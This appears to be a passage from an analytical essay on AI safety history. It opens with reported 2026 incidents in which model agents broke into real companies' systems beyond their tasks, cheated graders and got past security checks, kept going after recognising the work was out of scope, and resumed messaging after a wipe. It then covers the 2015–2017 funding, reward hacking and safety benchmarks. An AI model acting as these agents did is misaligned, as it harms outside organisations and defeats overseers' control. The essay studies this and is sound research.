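More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in. Nearly all were copies of one model reading the same messages, so their apparent consistency doesn't come from independent repeated runs.

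The agents were also highly competent at dividing up the work, sharing discoveries and getting deep into another company's systems. Their planning was much weaker, since many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help and were only looking for something useful. Their often erratic methods fit part of Hägele and colleagues' account, but hundreds of the agents kept to much the same aim for days.

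There is less evidence about correction. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of a shared software service, which they were also using to exchange messages. OpenAI replaced the service and wiped the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving messages again. The tendency persisted after OpenAI changed the agents' surroundings, but OpenAI had not retrained the model to remove it.

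The agents' behaviour responded to incentives. OpenAI's technical report says that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. In preliminary tests, the agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in its products.

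OpenAI described the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It added that the message board had exposed the models to conditions outside those they usually trained in. Reliability methods could have helped, since an agent that abstained from an impossible task would have had no reason to look for a way around it.

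But an unforeseen situation does not explain why the agents continued when they recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part on ethical grounds and a few others that limited what they did. Only three to six considered alerting a person, and none did.

There is stronger evidence of a badly specified objective. OpenAI found that a reward meant to measure whether agents could do a task had sometimes gone to agents that cheated. For example, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but found a way to copy the original and was rewarded anyway. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on.

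The result was probably a wrong goal in the sense used here, which was to pass regardless of the limits on how to do so. OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But a desire for a good score does not explain why some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. OpenAI attributes this improvised cooperation to training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool. If that is right, the cooperation is a case of goal misgeneralization.

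METR found many attempts to deceive the automatic scorer and get past security checks, but very few to deceive people. The incident is therefore weak evidence for the kind of long-term concealment in Bostrom's treacherous turn. The investigation had serious limits. METR could not run the main model, and it did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the diagnosis relies on OpenAI's own account for that part. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the records, and found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

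### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had to find a flag in a fictional setting and were told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

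Here the testers had given the models a false belief, so the most useful evidence is how each model responded to signs that its target was real.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

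Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026, and never reconsidered.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the application as unrelated to the exercise and stopped without being told to.

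Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. An unforeseen situation explains more here than it does in the Hugging Face case. The objective was also incomplete, because the instructions did not limit where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic thought that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

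The research model fits this diagnosis well. Like the robot with the wrong map, it changed course once it discovered its mistake, although it had already done some damage. Opus 4.7 fits less well, because it continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic attributes this to the model assuming that the real system was part of the challenge. That may be right for the two runs in which it reasoned this way, but a model that puts capturing the flag above the interests of outsiders would have behaved the same way.

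Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify because its factual mistake let it finish the task. If the cause was poor reasoning, its mistakes should hinder the task about as often as they help, whereas they should mostly help if the cause was a strong pull towards the flag. One run is not enough to tell which is true, and Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR that would include some access to the models. With that access, researchers could give Mythos 5 equally ambiguous evidence in two versions of the test, one where believing it is in a simulation lets it continue and one where the same belief means giving up the flag.

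## What the framing carried between the two communities

Nobody had agents like these to study in 2015. The AI risk community reasoned about hypothetical machines, the reliability researchers tested classifiers, and little evidence was relevant to both concerns. The reliability framing may still have joined the two groups by giving them something to work on together. If it did, money should have moved from one group to the other, and researchers should have taken up questions they had not worked on before. Between 2015 and 2017, money moved readily and researchers took up some of these questions, but few robustness researchers began to work on goals.

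### People with a foot in both groups

In his June 2015 essay, Steinhardt thanked Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky, Percy Liang, Luke Muehlhauser, Nick Beckstead and Nate Soares. Liang supervised Steinhardt's doctorate, Muehlhauser and Soares each directed MIRI at some point, and Karnofsky led the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had made risks from AI a priority that March. The acknowledgements in the longer survey of research questions that the Future of Life Institute published to go with its January agenda include Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom.

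Acknowledgements show that people talked, but not that they agreed. They also don't show that the framing brought anyone together, because some of these people may have known each other already.

Much of the contact between the groups depended on a handful of people who were involved in nearly every later step. Daniel Dewey co-wrote the January agenda, helped run the institute's grant programme, and then joined Open Philanthropy, where he investigated a large grant to Liang. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy, sat on the panel that reviewed the institute's grant applications, and later wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Steinhardt, Christiano and others. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Amodei argued for 11 proposals in the first round, of which ten advanced and four received grants.

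### The 2015 grants

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, and the institute invited researchers to apply for the first part of it. The call for proposals, published in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gave priority to research that would keep AI robust and beneficial even if it came to greatly exceed its current abilities. Applicants could study advanced AI directly or work on near-term problems whose solutions were likely to be important first steps towards solving long-term ones. Under the second option, a researcher studying how classifiers handle unfamiliar insects could apply without believing that superintelligence was coming.

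*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that nearly 300 applicants sought grants from the Future of Life Institute. The institute chose 37 and planned to give them about $7 million, though it now puts the total at $6.5 million. Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It considered robustness to changes of context one of several promising research directions, though with low confidence. It was also pleased that the review panel had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field.

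The table shows how many grants went to each purpose, based on the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Each project counts once, under the main result its investigators promised. Robustness includes making a system's conclusions or behaviour dependable, proving that they are, and detecting when they are not. Human values includes giving a system goals that people would endorse and keeping those goals intact as the system learns or modifies itself. Policy includes law, economics, strategy and forecasting.

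| Stated aim | Projects | Lead investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 8 | Aiken, Dietterich, Ermon, Li, Liang, Platzer, Rubinstein, Ziebart |
| Human values | 12 | Christiano, Conitzer, Evans, Fallenstein, Herd, Ramana Kumar, Ouyang, Rossi, Russell, Sotala, Steunebrink, Weld |
| Policy | 11 | Asaro, Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Roff, Selman, Vardi, Webb, Wellman, Wooldridge |
| Other | 6 | Parkes, Salamon, Steinhardt, Veloso, Wallach, Weller |

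Some of these classifications are debatable. Manuela Veloso's project on robots that explain their decisions and Adrian Weller's on AI agents that police other agents could also count as robustness, as could Ramana Kumar's and Bas Steunebrink's projects on machines that modify themselves. Moving all four would give 12 projects on robustness and ten on human values. But only four of the original eight robustness projects (those of Dietterich, Li, Liang and Ziebart) dealt mainly with unfamiliar inputs or changed conditions. The rest concerned proofs, guarantees for probabilistic reasoning, and attacks on learning systems.

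The count also doesn't reflect the size of the grants. A policy centre under Bostrom was to receive $1.5 million, more than three times as much as Liang's and Dietterich's projects combined. Steinhardt's $88,050 grant was for a summer programme for gifted high-school students.

The programme funded work on both concerns, but mostly in separate projects. Of the eight robustness summaries, only Liang's mentions human values, and none discusses how to control a system more capable than its makers. The projects on values overlap more with robustness. Christiano proposed a system that does what its human operator would have done if consulted. He recognised that it could cause harm by predicting the operator wrongly, so its safety would depend on how reliable its predictions were. Evans wanted to infer people's preferences without assuming that they act rationally, which is a problem of model misspecification.

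By contrast, Russell warns in his abstract that making a machine better at decisions may lead to worse outcomes if its objective is misaligned. Most reliability research did not address this problem.

### Shared workshops

The grants also paid for meetings, including a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, held in June 2016 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Steinhardt, Dietterich and Liang organised it with Weller and with Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. One organiser's report to the Future of Life Institute described a research community "coalescing nicely" around the questions discussed, such as how to estimate causal effects, resist attacks on training data, plan cautiously with a misspecified model, and guarantee that a learned policy meets formal requirements. Despite MIRI's role in organising the workshop,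 the topics in the report came almost entirely from the reliability side.

The exchange went in the other direction at a 22-day colloquium that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held in Berkeley around the same time. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, and Dietterich gave a talk on transparency. A two-day workshop on robustness and error tolerance combined the two concerns more closely than most of the grants had. Its description began with distribution shift, then added that a system capable of planning might have an incentive to hide failures that would lead people to shut it down.

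Bart Selman of Cornell took part in this workshop. Dietterich, Liang and Steinhardt are not on the participant list for it or for the next workshop, on specifying preferences.

### Accidents and the cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did more than any of these meetings to bring the two sets of questions together. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, grouped five problems as "accidents", meaning cases where a designer had a task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

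| Problem | Source of the accident | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Wrong objective | Knock over a vase because that is faster than going round it |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | Disable its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Right objective, but too expensive to check often | Throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
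| Safe exploration | Learning process | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Learning process | Use its office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The classification depends on what would happen if the robot learned perfectly. A robot rewarded only for speed would still knock over the vase, even if it knew what a vase was and that it would break. More data cannot help, because the objective gives the vase no value. By contrast, the factory robot's objective would lead it to work safely if its beliefs about factories were correct. Thus, although Amodei and colleagues called both events accidents, they did not treat a wrong objective as a kind of distribution shift.

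"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately avoided the AI risk community's usual examples. Much of the public discussion had concerned superintelligent agents with misspecified objectives. The paper argued that such extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. It aimed to present problems that were ready for experiments and relevant to the most advanced systems of the day.

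The older questions reappeared in different terms. Omohundro's chess robot, which increases its count of wins without playing, is much like a cleaning robot that covers its own cameras. Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", the AI risk community's term for a system that interferes with its own reward. They also cited work on stopping an agent from preventing its own shutdown, and called this an interesting problem in its own right.

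The paper had a sizeable literature to review on distributional shift and safe exploration. It had much less on side effects and reward hacking, and presented its suggestions for those problems as preliminary. Placing them beside distributional shift gave machine learning researchers a familiar starting point, but the methods for solving them were still missing.

### MIRI's machine learning agenda

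MIRI moved towards machine learning in the same year. Its earlier research had focused on the mathematics of idealised agents. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues asked what could go wrong if advanced AI resembled the learning systems of the time. They listed eight research topics. The first was "inductive ambiguity identification", which means getting a system to notice and tell people when its training examples leave the right answer open.

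This is Soares's concern about the tank photographs, now stated as a problem in machine learning. One existing approach they discussed was "knows what it knows" learning, in which a system must either answer accurately or admit that it doesn't know. In a simple version, it works like this:

1. The system starts with a list of rules that might be correct.
2. For each new case, it checks what every remaining rule implies.
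3. If the rules all agree, it gives their answer.
4. If they disagree, it asks a person and deletes every rule that was wrong.

Each question removes at least one rule, so a system that starts with a list of N rules asks at most N − 1 questions. Suppose each photograph has 20 yes-or-no features and one of them, perhaps the outline of a tank, gives the right label. The system will need at most 19 questions and will make no mistakes. If the correct label could instead depend on the features in any way, the system must ask about each of the 2²⁰ possible combinations, which is more than a million. It can also be confidently wrong if the correct rule was never on its list.

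Liang's "don't know" method relies on the same principle of agreement among rules. Here the two groups were working on the same technical question for different reasons. Liang wanted to avoid wrong answers, and MIRI also wanted to stop a powerful system from acting on a mistaken idea of what people valued.

The agreement covered only part of MIRI's list. Measures of a system's impact were close to the problem of side effects in *Concrete Problems*. But MIRI also wanted to remove a system's incentives to gain resources or resist correction, which ordinary robustness research did not address. MIRI also continued its earlier programme. In August 2016 its staff and regular collaborators held a workshop on decision theory and logic, which none of the eight robustness grantees attended.

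### An answer to the objection that it was too early

Sceptics had said that nobody could usefully study the safety of machines whose design was unknown. With the reliability framing, researchers could reply without forecasting future designs, because the faults already existed and could be studied now. They could experiment on a classifier that mistakes a leaf for an insect, and engineers could find out fairly quickly whether a fix worked. The fix would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

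This answers the objection for distribution shift. It covers wrong goals in much more capable systems only if the faults appear in weak systems and a remedy that works there keeps working as the systems improve.

One proposal in *Concrete Problems* for discouraging side effects is to penalise a robot for any difference between the room's present state and its original state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot would then resist changes made by anyone else.

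Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot earns ten points for moving a box and loses one point for every other object out of place. A worker comes in and moves five things. The robot loses 0.2 points for each one it puts back, so it gives up one point to avoid losing five. A more capable robot might also be able to lock the door, which would lose it only 0.5 points, so it would score higher by keeping the worker out. Both robots have the same objective, but only the more capable one has a reason to restrict people's movements.

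Experiments with the weak robot would have been useful. An engineer who saw it moving things back could try another proposal, which compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The robot would then not be penalized for the worker's five changes, while locking the door would count as five differences. But doing nothing is not always harmless. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

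Weak systems can show early versions of some wrong goals, but other wrong goals may leave no early trace. Bostrom's machine with the happy sponsor is helpful while it is weak, so an engineer who tested it then would find no fault to repair. Amodei and colleagues conceded a milder point, that an agent may have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, and suggested that this could explain why researchers had studied the problem so little. The claim that the faults already existed was therefore less true of wrong objectives than of distribution shift.

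One of the institute's grants went to a project on this question of timing. Its investigator, Owen Cotton-Barratt, did not expect superintelligent systems to have the architectures of 2015, which supports the sceptics' point that early work might not fit. But he observed that later researchers can work on long-term problems, while work on near-term ones has to be done now if it is to be done at all. This is a reason to start early even if superintelligence will probably come late, as long as an early arrival is not too unlikely.

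Later evidence has removed some of the uncertainty. Researchers found that the CoinRun agent, a small network, had learned a wrong goal that they could reproduce and partly correct. By 2026, OpenAI had found that its training sometimes rewarded cheating. Both cases favour the reply that researchers gave in 2016, but they do not establish that remedies tested on weak systems will work on systems that can conceal what they are doing.

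### The 2017 grant to Liang's group

In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for robustness research by Liang and three graduate students, about five times what the Future of Life Institute had recommended for him in 2015. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists the grant's aims as training younger researchers, making technical progress and establishing AI safety as a field.

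Liang planned to choose from four topics: resisting adversarial attacks, verifying that machine learning software works as designed, getting systems to detect when their predictions are unreliable, and using natural language to specify rewards and goals. Only the last was directly about goals. He thought he could make progress that experiments would confirm, and that the resulting principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the second claim would be much harder to evaluate.

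Another of Dewey's reasons for supporting the work was that he expected it to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning related to the risks of advanced AI, which could attract more and better researchers to those risks. Open Philanthropy was confident that Liang shared its interests and values, but it disagreed with him about which problems were most promising. It chose to leave his agenda open and keep discussing the matter. Liang had already changed Dewey's mind about one line of research by arguing for it.

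Liang expected to spend only about 20 per cent of his research time on the agenda. Open Philanthropy was optimistic about renewing its support, and thought that if it didn't, the most likely reason would be that Liang had found alignment research a poor fit for himself or his students.

### Who changed what they worked on

Steinhardt is the clearest example of a robustness researcher who also worked on goals. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and in 2017 he and Evans wrote about how machines could misread what people want. But he had already treated "mis-optimization" as a potential catastrophe in 2015, so the framing can hardly be what convinced him that goals mattered. Liang worked on goals to a lesser extent. He planned to specify them in natural language, and he continued to study distribution shift, including through the WILDS benchmark.

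Dietterich accepted funding from the AI risk community and spoke at its colloquium, but his research continued to focus on unknown unknowns. He published guarantees for detecting novel classes in 2018 and was still lecturing on open worlds in 2024. He also thought goals mattered, having told Kumar that the big risk was building the wrong system. Horvitz's work with Lakkaraju on confident errors likewise concerned what classifiers fail to recognise.

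The other robustness grantees show little sign of moving into research on goals or preferences. The Future of Life Institute's selection of publications from the programme includes their papers on covariate shift, probabilistic inference, privacy and formal proofs, and none of those titles concerns goals or preferences. The selection mostly dates from 2016, so it would miss anyone who took up that research later. Russell, Christiano and Evans did work on goals, but they had proposed to do so from the start.

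The small size of the grants may be part of the explanation. Open Philanthropy calculated that many of the three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, which it thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. It also reported that eight of the 37 grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement with close ties to the AI risk community, and that these recipients would probably have done similar work anyway. Grants that small could support a paper or a workshop, but they gave an established researcher little reason to change fields.

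Grantees reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and took part in or organised 87 workshops. After a programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted him, Russell also argued for including wording like the institute's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. That call was about systems that monitor and assess themselves, a subject closer to reliability than to goals.

By April 2017, Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more concerned about proposals that addressed AI safety only in name, from investigators who would have done the same research anyway. It did not name projects, to avoid damaging anyone's reputation, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 projects it had in mind.

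## The charge that the framing diluted the concern about goals

Some critics have a broader version of Open Philanthropy's complaint about projects that were AI safety only in name. They say that the reliability framing gave the name "safety" to problems that mainstream researchers already respected, and so weakened the concern about misaligned goals. Different critics have made different parts of the case, which combines four claims:

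1. The framing left out what was distinctive about the older concern, a capable system that competently pursues a goal nobody intended.
2. Companies would do most robustness research anyway, because their products need it.
3. Gains in robustness may only reflect gains in general capability.
4. A label as broad as "safety" moves attention and credit away from goals.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

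The complaint dates from when the framing first appeared. Early in 2015 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many in the AI risk community write, criticised Dietterich and Horvitz's January essay in a post now headed *(misleading title removed)*. Dietterich and Horvitz had remarked that machines taking instructions too literally was not a new problem, and the critic replied that an old problem can still be unsolved. The critic also thought their remedies, such as a system that notices failures in its own understanding, were hopelessly beyond existing AI. The more serious objection was that they had not engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control qualitatively harder. The critic suspected that they did not really believe in superintelligence and expected only an endless series of slightly better phone assistants.

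Steinhardt objected that the post was misleading because it had stopped quoting mid-paragraph, just after the sentence that placed doomsday scenarios closer to science fiction. In the missing lines, Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that much work remained and called on governments and philanthropists to fund it. The critic added the passage and dropped the original title. Another reader pointed out that both men were among the first signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, and suggested that their essay alluded to one of MIRI's open problems. The critic still maintained that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on the control of superintelligence.

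Their dismissal was mild compared with some others that month. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, quoted Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, calling a world enslaved or destroyed by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". Dietterich also argued against the intelligence explosion in print that year, so he had not ignored the older concern, but the critic was right that the essay did not answer it. One reader thought superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived slowly, and noted that Dietterich and Horvitz had not made that argument either.

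Paul Christiano later supplied terms for the difference. In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, Christiano (2016) treated safety, control and alignment as increasingly specific problems. Control meant getting a system to try to do the right thing. By 2018 he was using "alignment" for this, and called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. If an assistant buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. Learning about the preference would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. Christiano counted avoiding such mistakes as part of safety, but thought it less urgent because he hoped that systems would make fewer mistakes as they became more capable.

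Some of Christiano's readers thought that this narrow definition of alignment also diluted concern. Wei Dai, who often debated these questions with him, objected that it moved urgent problems out of alignment and implied that they mattered less. One of Dai's examples was a distribution shift that affects people instead of machines. An AI that sincerely wanted to help might give people so much power, or such unfamiliar choices, that they could no longer rely on their values to decide sensibly. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to set research priorities, but he still wanted to discuss the two problems separately.

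Another reply is that the reliability framing left out less than its critics thought. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that many safety failures are incorrect behaviour under distribution shift, and that nobody can design or learn in advance a reward function that is right for every situation. A system must therefore detect when it is uncertain and act cautiously. This would help when training is consistent with two goals, as in CoinRun, but not when a system is hiding a settled goal.

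MIRI also asked for more than most robustness researchers tried to deliver. Taylor and her colleagues (2016) wanted guarantees such as a system making no significant mistakes after a certain period. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it worked only because the system had not thought of a particular strategy. The guarantee that Dietterich's group found for detecting novel classes would not meet this standard, because it fails against an adversary.

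The first claim is therefore largely right about Dietterich and Horvitz's January essay and most technical work on robustness, but wrong about Russell and colleagues' agenda and Steinhardt's essay, which both discussed powerful systems with wrong goals.

### Whether companies would do the work anyway

In 2020 Andrew Critch, who had helped organise the 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, scored ten research areas by how much they would help with "existential safety", by which he meant preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores entirely subjective. The table gives his scores out of ten for six of the areas. Neglect measures a lack of technical progress, and the 2030 scores are forecasts.

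| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to distribution shift | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch wrote that robustness to changing surroundings had never been particularly neglected in the history of automation and probably never would be. Technology companies need it before they can release products, so even short-sighted commercial incentives strongly favor progress on it.

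The ranking is weaker support for the charge than it first appears, because preference learning, in which machines learn what people want, scored as low as robustness. Companies have a similar reason to work on it, since they want products that understand their customers. If commercial incentives make robustness research a diversion, the same is true of much research on goals. Critch's main worry was that researchers concentrated on aligning one AI system with one person, when existential safety also depends on interactions among many systems and institutions.

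He also gave AI safety some credit for the progress on robustness. Reinforcement learning researchers somewhat neglected the subject in 2015 but less so by 2020, partly because interest in AI safety had grown. Without the framing, some of that work might have happened later or not at all.

Companies also have a stronger incentive to prevent some failures than others. A car that stops whenever it rains loses customers, but a very rare failure that mostly harms outsiders may cost its maker little until it happens. Critch's own arithmetic shows how much the rare failures matter. Suppose people use AI for some risky operation a million times. To be even 55 per cent sure that none of these ends in catastrophe, they need to be 99.99994 per cent sure of each one:

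0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55

This allows a failure rate of 0.00006 per cent. By comparison, a thousand trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, which is 5,000 times higher. Critch added that an operation may be safe the first 1,000 times in a controlled setting and become unsafe as the setting changes. This is a distribution shift problem, and it was the main reason he gave research on distribution shift 4 out of 10 for educational value despite its low score for helpfulness.

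Research that companies would eventually do can also be worth doing early. Critch argued that companies can more easily dismiss a public demand as impossible if the techniques for meeting it are ten years away rather than one. He was thinking mainly of demands for fairness and interpretability, but the argument would also apply to a demand that AI systems be dependable in emergencies.

The incentives may also not apply to every part of the subject. Critch praised Dietterich for trying to extend research on robustness to the human institutions around a machine, and noted that the resulting paper had only eight citations. Plaut reports that researchers have widely studied how to detect distribution shift in image classification, but have studied it less in agents, where he thinks the greatest safety concerns arise. So the second claim is plausible for failures that customers notice, but much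 weaker for rare failures and for agents.

### Robustness and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether scores on safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They used "safetywashing" for the practice of presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For language models, the method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and medical knowledge.
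2. They combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as a single number could. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

The last step uses Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, it is:

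correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [ n × (n² − 1) ]

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by safety. Four of the models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 per cent. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average.

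For image models, the capability score was simply accuracy on ImageNet. The results for robustness varied greatly:

| Benchmark | What the model has to withstand | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard for image models | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Questions written to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typing errors, paraphrases and added sentences | 65.5% |
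| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes of wording | 45.8% |
| GCG | Computer-generated text that gets a model to answer harmful requests | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Tricks that people wrote for the same purpose | −31.4% |
| PGD | Tiny changes to pixels, calculated to cause an error | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |

A higher score always means a safer model, so the negative figures mean that more capable models tended to be slightly worse at resisting these attacks. The ImageNet-A result agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding that, for many distribution shifts, accuracy on the shifted data rises with accuracy on the original data. More capable models therefore handled difficult inputs better, but not deliberate attacks. Ren and colleagues made a similar distinction between fixed sets of hard examples and attacks that adapt to their target.

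For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, the answer depended on the formula. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent for language models, and a measure called root mean squared calibration error at only 20.1 per cent. The Brier score combines two things:

Brier score = squared calibration error + average of p × (1 − p)

Here p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, and a lower total is better. A model that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0 + 0.09. One that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0 + 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets a better score. A company could therefore present a better Brier score as evidence that its model's confidence had become more reliable, when only its accuracy had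 improved.

The third claim is therefore true of some measures of robustness and false of others. Tests of other properties are also mixed. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common tests of whether a model gives answers that people prefer, correlated with capability at 78.7 and 62.1 per cent. ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, reached 82.2 per cent. But more capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy (−66.8 per cent) and on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour (−49.9 per cent). Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested that tests of what a model knows about ethics correlate with capability, while tests of how it tends to act do not. That fits the AI risk community's old point that a system can know what people want and still pursue something else.

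Ren and colleagues harshly criticized that community's methods, calling alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research and listing the distinction between ordinary misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization among arguments they considered dubious. Their correlations do not show that the distinction is wrong, because a benchmark of everyday requests contains no case in which a capable system reveals a hidden goal. They acknowledged that if such cases persist as models improve, existing alignment benchmarks miss them.

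Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers leave safety properties that track capability to improve as models get larger, and work on problems that will remain. This is sensible advice for dividing up effort, but a correlation between rankings doesn't show that the improvement will be enough. If five models, from least to most capable, score 61, 62, 63, 64 and 65 per cent on a safety test, the rank correlation is 100 per cent, but the best model still fails more than a third of the time.

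A high correlation can also mean that safety research succeeded. If every leading developer adopts a good robustness technique, the most capable models will also be the most robust. Ren and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and said researchers could then move on to something else.

Ren and colleagues did not test anomaly detection, Dietterich's main line of work, so their results don't show whether performance on it correlates with capability. Kirichenko and colleagues' later results on abstention suggest that such abilities may not improve automatically as models grow. Most of the chat models in Ren and colleagues' sample were open ones from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may differ for 2026 systems. Their recommendation to report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability does not depend on the exact values they found.

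### Who gets the name "safety"

Ren and colleagues described three ways capability research gets labeled as safety research. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and applicants adapt their proposals to please funders. Open Philanthropy had a worry similar to the last one about its grantees in 2017. All three can happen with research on goals too, but a broad definition of safety makes them easier because more kinds of work qualify.

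A broad label need not hide the concern about goals if the categories under it stay distinct. The 2021 roadmap *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* lists alignment as one of four areas, alongside robustness, monitoring and external safety. In a later post, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors wrote the roadmap for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post covered many of the same areas and explained how each might reduce that risk. He also noted that most machine learning researchers already knew about adversarial robustness, while work on making systems averse to power remained extremely neglected. His account confirms part of the charge, since he and his co-authors chose a framing that left out much of their reason for concern. But they kept goals on the list, so academics who read the roadmap for the robustness problems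 also encountered alignment.

Others have made the opposite charge, that talk of existential risk crowded out other concerns. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) complained that the media had distorted the 2015 open letter and hyped it into doomsday scenarios. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argued that recent discussion had narrowed AI safety to preventing existential risk. They thought this could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt existential risk resist safety measures in general.

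To show how wide the field was, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and followed references from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates and kept 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk. From most to least common, these were:

1. noise and outliers;
2. lack of monitoring;
3. misspecified systems;
4. lack of control enforcement;
5. unsafe exploration;
6. adversarial attacks;
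7. distributions that change over time;
8. undesirable behaviour.

The largest group covers brittle classifiers and corrupted inputs. The smallest includes papers on agents that resist correction or seize their own reward signal, and on containing a superintelligence. These sizes don't prove the dilution charge, because research on goals is spread over several groups. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put the mismatch between an agent's goals and human preferences under control enforcement, and wrongly specified rewards under unsafe exploration. Changing distributions, the central problem of the reliability framing, was the second-smallest group, although some work on unfamiliar inputs went under noise and outliers.

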